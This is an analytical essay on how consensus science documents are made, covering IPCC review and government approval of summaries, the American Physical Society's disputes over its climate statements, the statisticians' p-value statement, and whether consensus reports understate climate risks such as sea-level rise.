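In 2007 the Working Group II chapter on Asia stated that, if warming continued, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high". Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt nearly that fast. The authors had taken the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article about one scientist's speculation.

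Reviewers questioned the claim that Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 before the IPCC published it. One pointed out that the next sentence contradicted it, because it said a fifth of the glacier area would remain in 2035. The Japanese government asked how certain the claim was. The authors answered the comments but kept the date, and the review editors did not make them check it. The IPCC admitted in January 2010 that its authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

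The claim did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, so governments did not debate it line by line. It was one sentence in a report of nearly 1,000 pages, and it did not affect the IPCC's main findings. But it was an alarming claim about the water supply of a large part of Asia, and the authors could have caught it by looking up the original source.

The InterAcademy Council's 2010 review of the IPCC, which also led to the new guidance on uncertainty, recommended that review editors use their authority more fully. Review editors would send authors a written summary of the most important criticisms, so that authors could answer those in detail and spend less time on minor points. The council also asked for clearer rules on sources outside scientific journals, a conflict-of-interest policy and an executive committee to act between the governments' meetings. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest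 policy, set up the committee and created a procedure for correcting errors in published reports. It did not adopt the proposal to shorten replies to minor points. Authors still answer every comment, which is good for transparency but leaves them with the workload the council wanted to reduce.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse different documents in different ways, which the IPCC calls approval, adoption and acceptance:

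| Term | What it applies to | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summaries for Policymakers | Discuss and agree on the text line by line |
| Adoption | The full synthesis report | Discuss and agree on it section by section |
| Acceptance | The full working group and special reports | Agree that the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line |

A government that accepts a chapter has therefore not agreed to every sentence in it. After acceptance, authors may change a chapter only to correct minor errors or make it consistent with the approved summary, and they must list the changes they make for consistency.

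Line-by-line approval developed gradually. Hughes (2024) recounts in *The Politics of Approval* that lobbyists for oil companies and environmental groups could suggest wording at the first sessions. The 1990 meeting on the first overall summary ended at four in the morning, a day late, with most delegates crowded round the podium shouting at each other. During the second assessment, a co-chair asked observer organisations to leave the discussion to governments.

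### Inside an approval session

A working group's co-chairs usually ask two authors from each chapter to help draft the summary and defend it at the session. The final version often reaches governments only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, which is hard on small delegations that have nobody at home to read it overnight.

The co-chairs present each sentence to the delegates, who may ask what it means, object to it or propose other words. The authors then explain the evidence and say whether the chapters support the proposed change. If the delegates still disagree, the co-chairs can send a few of them into a "huddle" with the authors, a short, informal talk at the side of the room. Harder disputes go to a contact group, chaired by two governments and open to any others. Any wording these groups produce must return to the full session.

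Pete Smith, a soil scientist at the University of Aberdeen, described the 2019 session on climate and land in ECO Magazine. One contact group spent two days on a single figure. Delegates and authors worked through the last night until after midday.

The authors can reject any statement that the chapters don't support, but they can't stop governments from removing a supported one. A single determined government can block a sentence until the others agree to soften or drop it. The rules allow governments to record differing views when they can't reach consensus, but the session's chairs want an agreed text, and deleting a sentence is often the quickest way to get one.

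### How summaries change

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts and final versions of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Every summary grew by between 17% and 53%. In the fifth assessment, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

They then classified all 886 changes to one of these summaries, the 2014 text on impacts and adaptation. The summary's authors had made 598 of the changes (67.5%) before the governments met. These mostly made the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The other 288 came during the session and more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy. They also accounted for 46% of the growth in length.

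This is good evidence that governments do not spend most of a session cutting. It says less about their influence, because the authors made the earlier changes partly in response to governments' written comments. A count of changes also treats a corrected typing error and a deleted finding alike. And the researchers were assessing work they knew from the inside, since one of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that produced the summary. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

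Governments made half of the summaries easier to read and half harder, according to a simple measure based on word and sentence length.

Two of the eight summaries lost much more text than the rest, relative to how much was added. Mach and colleagues found that for every 100 words added, 47 were deleted from the 2007 summary on impacts and 33 from the 2014 summary on mitigation, compared with 7 to 17 from the others. Participants remembered both approval sessions as unusually tense.

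### The 2014 dispute over country groups

At the 2014 mitigation session in Berlin, governments cut three figures and ten panels of figures that showed emissions by region or by countries' income. They objected to how the countries were grouped, not to the data. The 1992 UN climate convention gives developed countries heavier duties than developing ones, and its list of developed countries has barely changed since. Sorting countries by income instead draws attention to the rapid growth of emissions in middle-income countries such as China. Several developing countries feared that richer ones would use the figures to demand more of them.

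Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, covered the argument that followed among the report's authors. David Victor and two colleagues objected in the journal *Science* that governments had removed information that policymakers needed. Navroz Dubash and colleagues replied in effect that no way of grouping countries is neutral. A chart of recent emissions by income makes emerging economies look responsible, whereas a chart of emissions per person or since 1850 does the same for rich countries. According to Mach and colleagues, Dubash's group advised authors to work more closely with governments on such material instead of trying to shield it from politics.

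I find Dubash's diagnosis convincing, but it supports adding a second chart more than deleting the first. Readers who saw both could have judged how much the choice of groups mattered.

The session also cut the section on international cooperation from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, one of the authors responsible for that subject, criticised the result. In Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he complained that some commentators had presented him as an opponent of the whole IPCC, although he had criticised only what approval did to one section. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the passages about ethics, has written about bargaining with delegates over a few sentences. The section containing those sentences grew by 13%.

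The deleted material remained in the underlying report. Smith argues that cutting it from the summary drew attention to it, because people went to the longer version to see what was missing. Specialists and journalists probably did, but an official who read only the summary would not have known to look.

Some contested findings survive government review because their authors have prepared for objections. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the carbon budget entered the IPCC's reports, the chapter's authors had heard that governments might object and had made sure they could support every sentence. Governments approved the carbon budget passage last of all the parts of the summary, and it grew from 145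 words to 275.

### The 2023 synthesis report

Journalists can't normally attend approval sessions. The exception is the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that publishes daily accounts of international environmental talks. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* summarises what it recorded in March 2023, when governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report:

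- Finland wanted the text to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not go in.
- China opposed a footnote giving the emissions cuts needed by 2035 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It accepted the same figures in a table.
- Germany wanted the text to stress the limits of carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at power stations and factories. Saudi Arabia resisted, and the limits went into a footnote.
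- India, Bolivia and China wanted a reference to transferring technology from rich countries to poor ones. The United States opposed it, and it did not go in.

EcoWatch presents these edits as major emitters weakening the message. That description fits the first and third, but the 2035 figures stayed in the text, and the last dispute was about what rich countries owe poor ones. Very different governments used the same power to remove or move what they disliked. No government got a false statement into the text in any of these cases.

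The session overran, and many delegates from poorer countries had to leave. By the last day, nobody from Africa was in the room, and the Brazilian delegate said nobody from South America would be there once he left. Those who stayed agreed informally to change the text only when they had to, but absent governments still could not object or ask for a clearer sentence.

### Whose comments authors accept

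Governments can also influence a summary through its authors. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied governments' written comments on the 2022 mitigation summary. Authors were more likely to accept a government's comment if one of the section's authors worked in that country. This held for both additions and deletions, and the changes affected the substance of the text.

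Crippa and Bayer don't think governments pressured authors, because those who worked directly for a government did not favour its comments. They suggest that academics are instead motivated by the hope of appointments or of research funding in their own fields. A more innocent explanation may be that officials often consult the country's leading experts and so tend to share their views. In a survey experiment with 225 IPCC authors, the researchers randomly varied which government had supposedly made a comment, and this made no difference to whether authors accepted it. They attribute this to differences from real reviewing, where authors decide in teams and can cite the full report to justify a choice. The result still makes simple national loyalty a less likely explanation.

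If the pattern is real, it helps the countries that supply the most authors. Hughes found that the United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34% of the people who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments. She sees approval as the stage where developing countries can challenge a text written mostly by northern scientists. Her view makes it harder to treat every government objection as interference with science.

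### What each side gains

Scientists put up with government approval because it makes a summary harder for governments to dismiss. Smith writes that once governments have approved a summary, it stops being the authors' document and becomes the governments'. A minister can dismiss a journal article by finding another that disagrees, but her own delegation has accepted the summary word by word.

Approving an IPCC report makes it harder, but not impossible, for a government to distance itself from the report later. Governments approved the special report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018. At the UN climate summit two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and were willing only to note it. They did not have to show that it was wrong. Approval probably does more to stop governments disputing the basic facts in negotiations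 than to make them act on those facts.

In return, governments can keep embarrassing findings out of the summary. The price seems acceptable for well-established physical science, where the authors can defend a sentence with several kinds of evidence and the 2013 carbon budget came through intact. It is much higher for questions such as which countries' emissions are growing or whether treaties have worked, because there the embarrassing finding may be the one a policymaker most needs. Readers should not take a gap in the summary as a sign that the authors had nothing to report. (Whether the findings that remain are too mild is a separate question, since scientists can be cautious without any help from governments.)

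### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

The need for consensus can also stop governments from deciding when to publish. They have failed to agree on dates for the seventh assessment's three main reports at all six sessions from Istanbul in January 2024 to Addis Ababa in October 2026. In earlier cycles, governments routinely followed the advice of the scientists leading the work, according to the Norwegian news report *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026). The scientists leading the current cycle advise publishing all three reports in 2028.

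The Addis Ababa session reduced seven proposals to four before the chair, Jim Skea, suspended it. Bomzan gives the dates:

| Option | Working Group I (physical science) | Working Group II (impacts) | Working Group III (mitigation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

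Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports out before the Paris Agreement's global stocktake ends at the climate summit in late 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The stocktake is meant to guide countries' next emissions targets and decisions on climate finance. If the reports on impacts and mitigation come out in 2029, governments will have to make those decisions with evidence from 2022. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief the delay was a "travesty".

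India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. The IPCC appointed the authors only in August 2025, so even the later options leave them less than three years for the first report. Saudi Arabia argues that a compressed schedule would make reviews overlap and put approval sessions too close together for governments with few climate officials to manage. India says that scientists in developing countries need time to take part properly, and that the IPCC's work goes beyond serving one UN review. Russia thinks the risks of waiting, such as authors dropping out or the research going out of date, are minimal.

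The problem this group describes is real, though its large fossil fuel producers may have other motives for raising it. The delegates who had to leave Interlaken in 2023 came from poorer countries. In March 2026, the provisional agenda for the Bangkok session left out the timeline, so some members with limited resources stayed home, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Governments added the item on the first day anyway.

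Still, many of the poorest countries are on the other side. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that both camps at the previous session cited the inclusion of developing countries in support of their positions. Option 1's spacing is not unusually tight either, since governments approved the sixth assessment's reports on impacts and mitigation about five weeks apart. Paying for more delegates and reviewers from poor countries would address the problem more directly than a one-year delay.

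The governments that want the reports early can no longer get everything they wanted. The technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts and officials go through the evidence, ends in June 2028, and under all four options at most the physical science report would be ready by then. Options 1 and 4 would get the other two reports to ministers before the summit, but too late for the technical phase. Governments foresaw this timing mismatch in 2017, when they considered making the assessment cycle five years long, or ten with an update halfway. The group they set up to choose could not agree.

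The Addis Ababa session also ended without a budget. Governments resumed the session online in December and agreed a budget for 2027, which La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* put at $11.7 million. As of 5 December, they had still not set dates for the reports. The IPCC said it could now continue work on all its planned reports, but Robert McSweeney of Carbon Brief had heard that the decision covered work only up to the next session, in Singapore in March 2027. Delegates there will discuss the timeline again and are due to consider the cycle's first special report, on climate change and cities.

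## Position statements by scientific societies

A few dozen people usually write and approve a scientific society's position statement, even when the society has tens of thousands of members.

### How a society makes a statement

The American Physical Society (APS), the largest physics society in the United States, has more than 50,000 members. Under the APS *Board and Council Joint Oversight Policies and Procedures* (2026), any member can propose a statement. The Panel on Public Affairs, a committee, decides whether to pursue the proposal and, if so, writes the draft. The elected Council comments on the draft, and the Board of Directors votes on whether to show it to the members, who then have at least 30 days to comment.

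The panel decides whether the comments justify any changes. The Board and then the Council vote on the result. They can only approve the text or return it with written objections, and a second refusal normally ends the process. Each statement comes up for review after five years.

The APS rules do not require a systematic search for evidence or the outside review that a National Academies study goes through. The panel's chair must make sure that drafters use members' expertise, but the panel covers a wide range of subjects. At the October 2014 meeting where it voted on a climate statement, it also discussed helium supplies, physics teachers and tactical nuclear weapons.

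Members of a society can comment on a draft statement but don't vote on it, so they have not agreed to it in the way that committee members agree to a report they sign. The American Anthropological Association's *Policy and Procedure for Statements* sets the goal of representing as broad a consensus of members as possible, which is hard to achieve if most members don't comment.

### The word "incontrovertible"

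The American Physical Society (APS) adopted its first climate statement after the American Geophysical Union asked it to sign the Union's statement. According to *Climate Statement Gets Renewed Scrutiny* (APS News, 2009), the APS Council preferred to write its own. The Council modified a panel's draft and passed the statement in November 2007 with one vote against. APS rules did not yet give members a chance to comment before the vote.

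The 157-word text included the sentence "The evidence is incontrovertible: Global warming is occurring" and called for emissions cuts "beginning now". The word "incontrovertible" applied to the existence of warming, not its cause. The IPCC had called the warming "unequivocal" the same year. But many physicists, including some who had no doubts about climate change, disliked any suggestion that evidence is beyond question.

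In July 2009 more than 50 current and former members asked the Council to replace the whole statement. Six of them, including Council member Robert Austin, publicised the request in *Nature* (Singer, Lewis and colleagues, *Petitioning for a revised statement on climate change*, 2009). The proposed text, in *An Open Letter to the Council of the American Physical Society* (2009), described recent temperature changes as "neither exceptional nor persistent". By November the petition had 160 signatures, according to Physics World's *APS rejects plea to alter stance on climate change* (2009). That was about 0.3% of the society's 47,000 members.

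The society's president appointed six physicists, led by Daniel Kleppner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to review the statement. The Council took their advice and rejected the replacement text. *Council Keeps Current Climate Change Statement*, in APS News, reports that nobody voted for the replacement and that even Austin voted against it. The Council then voted 27 to 5 to have the panel review the original statement's "clarity and tone". William Happer, a Princeton physicist who had helped lead the petition, called this "a big victory". An APS spokeswoman replied that the Council had rejected the replacement outright.

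Neither side could show what most members thought. One councillor, James Brasseur, sorted the first 180 emails he received and found that 63% supported the statement and 37% opposed it, as Lucibella reported in APS News. But many of the emails followed a mass mailing by the petition's organisers. Austin wanted members to have a formal say in future statements. Brasseur opposed letting them vote, because they might adopt a scientifically unsound statement.

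### The 2010 commentary

The panel answered the complaints about tone with a commentary of more than 800 words, which the society attached to the statement. A subcommittee consulted climate scientists by teleconference and drafted it within about a month. The society then emailed the draft to 46,034 members. APS News' *Council Passes Addendum to Climate Change Statement* (2010) reports that 1,767 of them sent comments, 55% favourable and 26% unfavourable. About 460 people, or 1% of those asked, commented unfavourably, and some of them may have thought the commentary conceded too much.

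The American Physical Society's Council called the evidence for warming "compelling" in its *Climate Change Commentary* (2010) but acknowledged that "incontrovertible", a word in the society's official statement, was "rarely used in science". The Council kept the word in the statement, even though its own commentary admitted that this part was badly phrased.

The commentary also shows why outside review is useful. It gave a range of 1°C to 3°C for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a chance of much more. In its 2007 report, the IPCC had given roughly that range for the warming at the moment of doubling, and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C once the climate had settled. The commentary did not specify which kind of warming its range described, and a specialist reviewer would probably have asked.

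### Two resignations

Harold Lewis, a retired physicist who had been a member for 67 years, resigned in October 2010. In *Prof. Hal W. Lewis resigns from the American Physical Society*, Lewis (2010) called global warming a "pseudoscientific fraud" driven by research money. He also alleged that a few people had written the 2007 statement over lunch, that the Kleppner committee was secret and never spoke to sceptics, and that the society had blocked a petition for a new group on climate science.

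Some of these complaints were wrong or exaggerated. APS News had published the names of all six committee members, although only APS members could read their report. But the complaint about the drafting had some basis, since the society itself had reported that the Council changed the panel's draft. The petitioner Roger Cohen claimed that the panel had approved a more moderate version.

The society replied that its officers had no financial stake in climate funding and that relatively few members did climate research. Cohen alleged in his rejoinders, in *response from APS and those petitioning the APS*, that people who had reviewed the statement had ties to BP and to a bank with green investments. He also mentioned a second petition, for an independent assessment, with 267 signatures.

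Ivar Giaever, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics and signed the 2009 petition, resigned from the American Physical Society in September 2011. Corneliussen (2011), in *WSJ editorial supports Nobel laureate's resignation from American Physical Society*, quotes a report that Giaever objected to calling the evidence for man-made climate change "incontrovertible". The society had used the word only for the warming itself.

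Earlier that year, the Council had given initial approval to a bylaw requiring a member comment period and the recusal of anyone with a conflict of interest. The rules are much the same today.

### The 2014 workshop

When the American Physical Society's statement on climate change came up for review, the panel assigned it to a subcommittee under Steven Koonin, a physicist at New York University who had been BP's chief scientist and an Energy Department official. In January 2014 the subcommittee held a one-day workshop in Brooklyn with six climate scientists. The public transcript, *Climate Change Statement Review Workshop* (2014), is more than 460 pages long.

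Three of the speakers, William Collins, Isaac Held and Benjamin Santer, broadly represented the mainstream view. John Christy, Judith Curry and Richard Lindzen disputed parts of it. Koonin limited the discussion to physical science and warned that "unsupported appeals to authority" would not persuade the society's members. Each speaker had 30 minutes, then took questions from the subcommittee and then from the other experts.

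Few societies let outsiders see so much of their reasoning. But having three speakers on each side at the workshop falsely made the field look evenly divided, and the subcommittee had no climate specialist to correct that impression. Collins told its members that an estimate in their notes had left out a large uncertainty. Robert Rosner, a member of the subcommittee, later said that physicists at the workshop had found the sceptics' scientific case "extremely weak".

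The following month, the panel voted 15 to 4 against keeping the 2007 text, according to the American Physical Society's *Panel on Public Affairs Meeting* (2014). The remaining options included having no statement. Koonin's subcommittee then drafted a text giving human and natural causes equal weight, according to an unnamed source cited in *Semantic battle among physicists forces a restatement of their stance* (Vaidyanathan, 2015). In June a different subcommittee proposed an alternative. Koonin resigned in August, and in September he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that climate science was "not settled".

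Vaidyanathan described a "coup d'état" against Koonin. The American Physical Society denied this in *APS Corrects Misstatements in ClimateWire Article* (2015), saying that he had left to publish a more detailed view than a short statement allowed. The two accounts are partly compatible, since losing an argument over a draft gives a person more reason to publish his own view.

The panel approved the new draft in October 2014 by 14 votes to 1, with three abstentions. More than 1,100 members commented, and the American Physical Society's *Panel on Public Affairs Meeting* (2015) describes them as "overwhelmingly supportive". In the text the Council approved in November 2015, "more compelling than ever" had replaced "more certain than ever" as the description of the link between greenhouse gases and warming. After the workshop, Curry had given the society an A+ for its process, but said that the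 draft "beggars belief".

### What changed between 2007 and 2021

| | 2007 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Emissions "affect the Earth's climate" | "Increasingly dominant effect" on warming since mid-century | Greenhouse gases are "the dominant driver" |
| Natural variability | Not mentioned | "Significant" | Not mentioned |
| Main scientific difficulty | Accurate prediction | Observing, interpreting and projecting change | Projecting, adapting to and limiting change |
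| Time for action | "Now" | "Next few decades" | "Next decade or two" |

The 2015 text was firmer than the 2007 one about the human share of the warming, but it added that the size of future effects was "uncertain". The 2021 revision dropped that phrase and the reference to natural variability. Barnstone (2022) reports in *APS Council Approves Revised Statement on Earth's Changing Climate* that the Council approved the revision unanimously.

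The 2021 statement is still the society's position, although it came due for review in November 2026. In *Letter from APS leadership*, Bagger (2025) criticised the Energy Department report by the Climate Working Group as "directly at odds" with the statement. Three of the report's five authors, Christy, Curry and Koonin, had taken part in the Brooklyn workshop.

### Did the society overreach?

The society defended itself against Lewis by pointing out that few of its members studied the climate. This was a good answer about money, but it also cast doubt on the society's expertise. According to Philip Taylor, a member of the panel, the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert made a similar complaint about the 2014 subcommittee. Johnson (2015), the society's press secretary, answered that the way gases absorb heat is basic physics and that more than 500 members belonged to its climate group.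 That was about 1% of the membership. Knowing the physics of heat also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how quickly governments should cut emissions.

But the leading petitioners were open to the same objection. Happer was an atomic physicist, and Giaever had won his Nobel Prize for work on electron tunnelling. They also wanted the society to adopt claims that contradicted most of the specialist literature.

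The IPCC's fifth assessment found it "extremely likely" that humans were the dominant cause of warming since 1950, but the society did not put it as plainly until 2021. Its defenders could say that a tiny minority caused this delay. However, the 2007 statement remained in force until 2015, the society would have reviewed it after five years even without a petition, and the panel chose the cautious 2015 wording after Koonin had left. The petitioners were right about one word and about the lack of consultation, but their replacement text would have made the statement much less accurate.

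The society took the evidence for its 2021 statement from IPCC reports, so its agreement with the IPCC is not an independent check. Counting how many societies agree can have the same problem, since many may rely on the same assessments. In 2016, 31 scientific organisations and coalitions signed a letter to Congress on climate change, according to *Scientific Societies Issue Statement to Congress Reaffirming Climate Science Consensus* (AIP's FYI, 2016). The APS abstained because it preferred its own wording.

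### The statisticians' statement on p-values

In 2016, the American Statistical Association (ASA) issued a statement on p-values, a subject within its members' expertise. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if a particular assumption, usually that there is no effect, were true. Researchers commonly call a result "statistically significant" if the p-value is below 0.05.

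Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to see whether it is fair. With 60 heads, the p-value is about 0.057, and with 61 it is about 0.035. One extra head makes the result "significant", although it barely changes the evidence. A p-value of 0.035 also does not mean there is a 3.5% chance that the coin is fair, since an ordinary coin from someone's pocket would still almost certainly be fair.

Ronald Wasserstein, executive director of the American Statistical Association (ASA), assembled more than two dozen experts with differing views. He and Nicole Lazar wrote in *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016) that agreement took longer than expected. The group settled on six principles, including that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect and that nobody should base a conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The group listed alternative methods without choosing among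 them, and the association published participants' commentaries, some of them critical, alongside the statement.

This was a sensible way to handle a real disagreement, but it did not tell researchers what to do instead. In 2019 Wasserstein, Allen Schirm and Lazar went further in an editorial in an ASA journal, urging scientists to stop using the term "statistically significant". They argued that a sharp cutoff leads people to treat nearly identical results as opposites. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific methods at Stanford University, objected that without a rule fixed in advance, researchers would find it easier to present weak results as discoveries.

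Because Wasserstein ran the American Statistical Association (ASA), many readers mistook the editorial for its official position. The ASA's president, Karen Kafadar, appointed a task force to clear up the confusion. In 2021 the task force defended p-values and significance tests as useful when properly applied and interpreted. The 2016 principles remained in place after this dispute because they had never required anyone to abandon the term "statistically significant".

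### What to check in a society's statement

To assess a society's statement, a reader needs to know who drafted it, what evidence they used, who voted on it and whether the society published any dissent. Members of a general policy panel drafted the American Physical Society's 2021 climate statement, but they listed their IPCC sources in footnotes. Some of the footnotes seem to be mixed up, because the sentence on causes cites a finding about faster ocean warming and the sentence on acceleration cites one about causes. Ordinary members could comment but not vote. The panel approved the text by 12 votes to 1, according to the society's *POPA OCT 2021 Meeting Minutes* (2021), but the published statement does not mention the dissenting vote or the reason for it.

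## Whether consensus reports are too cautious

The physicists who petitioned the American Physical Society thought its climate statement was too strong. Some climate scientists, by contrast, think the need to agree leads the IPCC's authors to understate the danger.

### Four different charges

People who call a consensus report too cautious may mean any of four things, and one of them can be true of a report when the others are not.

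| Charge | How a unanimity rule could cause it | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate is too mild | The group moves away from the previous figure only as far as its most reluctant member will go | Outcomes that keep turning out worse than the best estimate |
| The range is too narrow | Members keep only the values that all of them find plausible | Outcomes that fall outside the range more often than the authors led readers to expect |
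| Poorly understood dangers are missing | Members who can't agree on a number print none | Credible estimates in the research, or in the report's own chapters, that the summary lacks |
| The wording is too soft | Members settle on the strongest term that nobody rejects | Private estimates, collected before the discussion, that are firmer than the published text |

Suppose three experts expect the sea to rise by 20–60 cm, 30–90 cm and 40–150 cm. The only values all three find plausible are 40–60 cm. If they published that range, they would appear more certain than any of them is, because their disagreement narrowed it.

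A unanimity rule can hold back revisions in either direction, though. If new research suggested less danger, a reluctant member could keep an alarming old figure in place just as easily. Unanimity therefore better explains why reports might be slow to change than why they might be mild. To explain a consistent lean towards mildness, critics need a reason why authors would resist alarming findings more than reassuring ones.

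The charge that reports word their findings too softly is the hardest to test, because panels rarely record what members thought privately. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues (2019) counted the confidence and likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science and judged the language remarkably conservative. But a finding may be rated medium confidence because the evidence for it is only moderate, so a count of terms can't show that the authors were more confident than their wording suggested.

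### West Antarctica in the 2007 report

The West Antarctic ice sheet contains enough ice to raise sea levels by about five metres. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, so if the edge thins enough to float, the ice behind it may start to retreat too. In 2001 the IPCC thought it very unlikely that rapid changes in the ice sheets would speed up sea-level rise this century.

In early 2002, much of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula disintegrated, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Scientists also saw glaciers accelerating in West Antarctica and Greenland. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged that its ice-sheet models lacked some of the processes responsible.

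In the 2007 Summary for Policymakers, the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, depending on emissions. It labeled these figures a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The IPCC did include a small amount for faster ice flow by assuming that the recent acceleration would neither grow nor fade. This added about 3.5 cm over 110 years, according to the report's sea-level chapter. The summary also said that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher if ice flow instead increased in line with global temperature, and that larger values could not be excluded.

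*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes other options the report's writers had. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models and explained the models' faults, or published the results of several simpler methods. They could also have labelled their figures a probable lower bound. They considered the simpler methods but rejected them, partly because that research was new and had not yet been peer reviewed.

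O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) interviewed people involved for *The rapid disintegration of projections* and concluded that the earlier consensus collapsed mainly because of the new observations. The way the IPCC had organised its chapters and writing teams made the uncertainty harder to handle. They also report that no interviewee mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, in passages that Curry (2012) reproduces in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*.

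The omission seems to have depended more on what one team considered good enough evidence for a number than on any rule requiring agreement. Other IPCC authors had the same problem in the same assessment and still published numbers. Those working on climate sensitivity showed the full spread of estimates. Working Group II had medium confidence that warming of 1–4°C would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, raising the sea by 4 to 6 metres or more over centuries to millennia.

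### How people read the numbers

Many journalists compared the new upper figure of 59 cm with the 88 cm in the 2001 report and concluded that the IPCC had become less worried. According to Climate and Capitalism's *How High Will the Waters Rise?* (2007), Canada's National Post wrote that the summary "tones down warnings". In *March of the Lemmings*, Gattuso (2007) complained that the media had ignored the good news.

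The climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf (2007), in *The IPCC sea level numbers*, showed that most of the fall came from changes in what the IPCC was counting:

| Step | Upper figure |
|---|---|
| 2001 report, as published | 88 cm |
| Remove the allowance for uncertainty about land ice | 70 cm |
| Stop at 2095 instead of 2100 | 65 cm |
| Use a 90% range instead of a 95% range | 62 cm |
| 2007 report, as published | 59 cm |

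On this comparison the drop was about 3 cm rather than 29 cm, though some smaller technical differences remained. Meanwhile, scientists had become less sure about the ice.

Rahmstorf was in the German delegation that helped to approve the summary. The delegation proposed removing the small ice-flow allowance from the table, so that readers could see exactly what the range left out. Nobody supported this, and the authors objected that they couldn't recalculate the figures quickly. He also tried to get the summary to mention that the sea had risen by 1.8 mm a year between 1961 and 2003, while the models gave only 1.2 mm, but that comparison appeared only in the full report.

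*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus drew attention to the expected outcome and fixed the numerical estimate of it in policymakers' minds. It argued that governments had needed a show of agreement when the basic science was in doubt, but by 2007 they needed to know about the extreme possibilities that a consensus might leave out.

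In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group, and several colleagues called these statements misleading and pointed out that the summary discussed the missing ice in words. Oppenheimer's group answered that readers notice the numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications. The headlines suggest that Oppenheimer's group was right about readers. But Solomon was right that the authors had hidden nothing, so the charge of leaving out a danger applies to the 2007 range but not to the whole report.

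### What later reports did

The IPCC's 2013 report included rapid ice flow in its main range for sea-level rise. It added that if the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet resting below sea level collapsed, the rise could be well above that range, though probably by no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

The Sixth Assessment went further. Its main range for sea level rise by 2100 was 0.63 to 1.01 metres with very high emissions, according to ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*. It also described a separate "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" that combines several poorly understood processes: ice shelves break up early, the Antarctic ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland loses ice faster than expected. RealClimate quotes the IPCC's estimate that this could add more than another metre by 2100. The IPCC could not rule out a total of nearly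 2 metres by then, or 5 metres by 2150.

The IPCC's graph shows the storyline as a dashed curve outside the shaded likely range. The IPCC based the curve partly on surveys of experts, which it had not used for its 2007 range. Planners now have a number for the danger, but the IPCC could not say how low the likelihood behind the label "low-likelihood" was, because it had low confidence in projections of these processes.

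### The "least drama" argument

Brysse and colleagues think the West Antarctic case is part of a wider pattern. They argue that scientists value restraint and objectivity, and so demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". It would make authors resist alarming findings in particular, which a unanimity rule alone gives them no reason to do.

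Their main evidence comes from studies that compared IPCC projections with what happened:

- In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 mm a year.
- Arctic summer sea ice shrank much faster than the models projected, with a record low in 2007 and another in 2012.
- Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the range projected in 2001.
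- None of the IPCC's projections had included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost (long-frozen ground) would release.

Researchers who argue that consensus reports are too cautious acknowledge some exceptions. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, overestimated warming and sea-level rise, and its 2007 report made slightly stronger claims about hurricanes than a later expert group did.

Brysse and colleagues use the dispute over what killed the dinosaurs to show that the habit of caution is older than climate politics. Many geologists resisted the idea of a giant meteorite, and one palaeontologist thought his colleagues preferred the least astonishing explanation. Climate scientists may also have had more practical reasons for caution. Hansen (2007), a climate modeller at NASA, recalled that after John Mercer warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate, the scientists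 who called him alarmist seemed to have more success getting research money.

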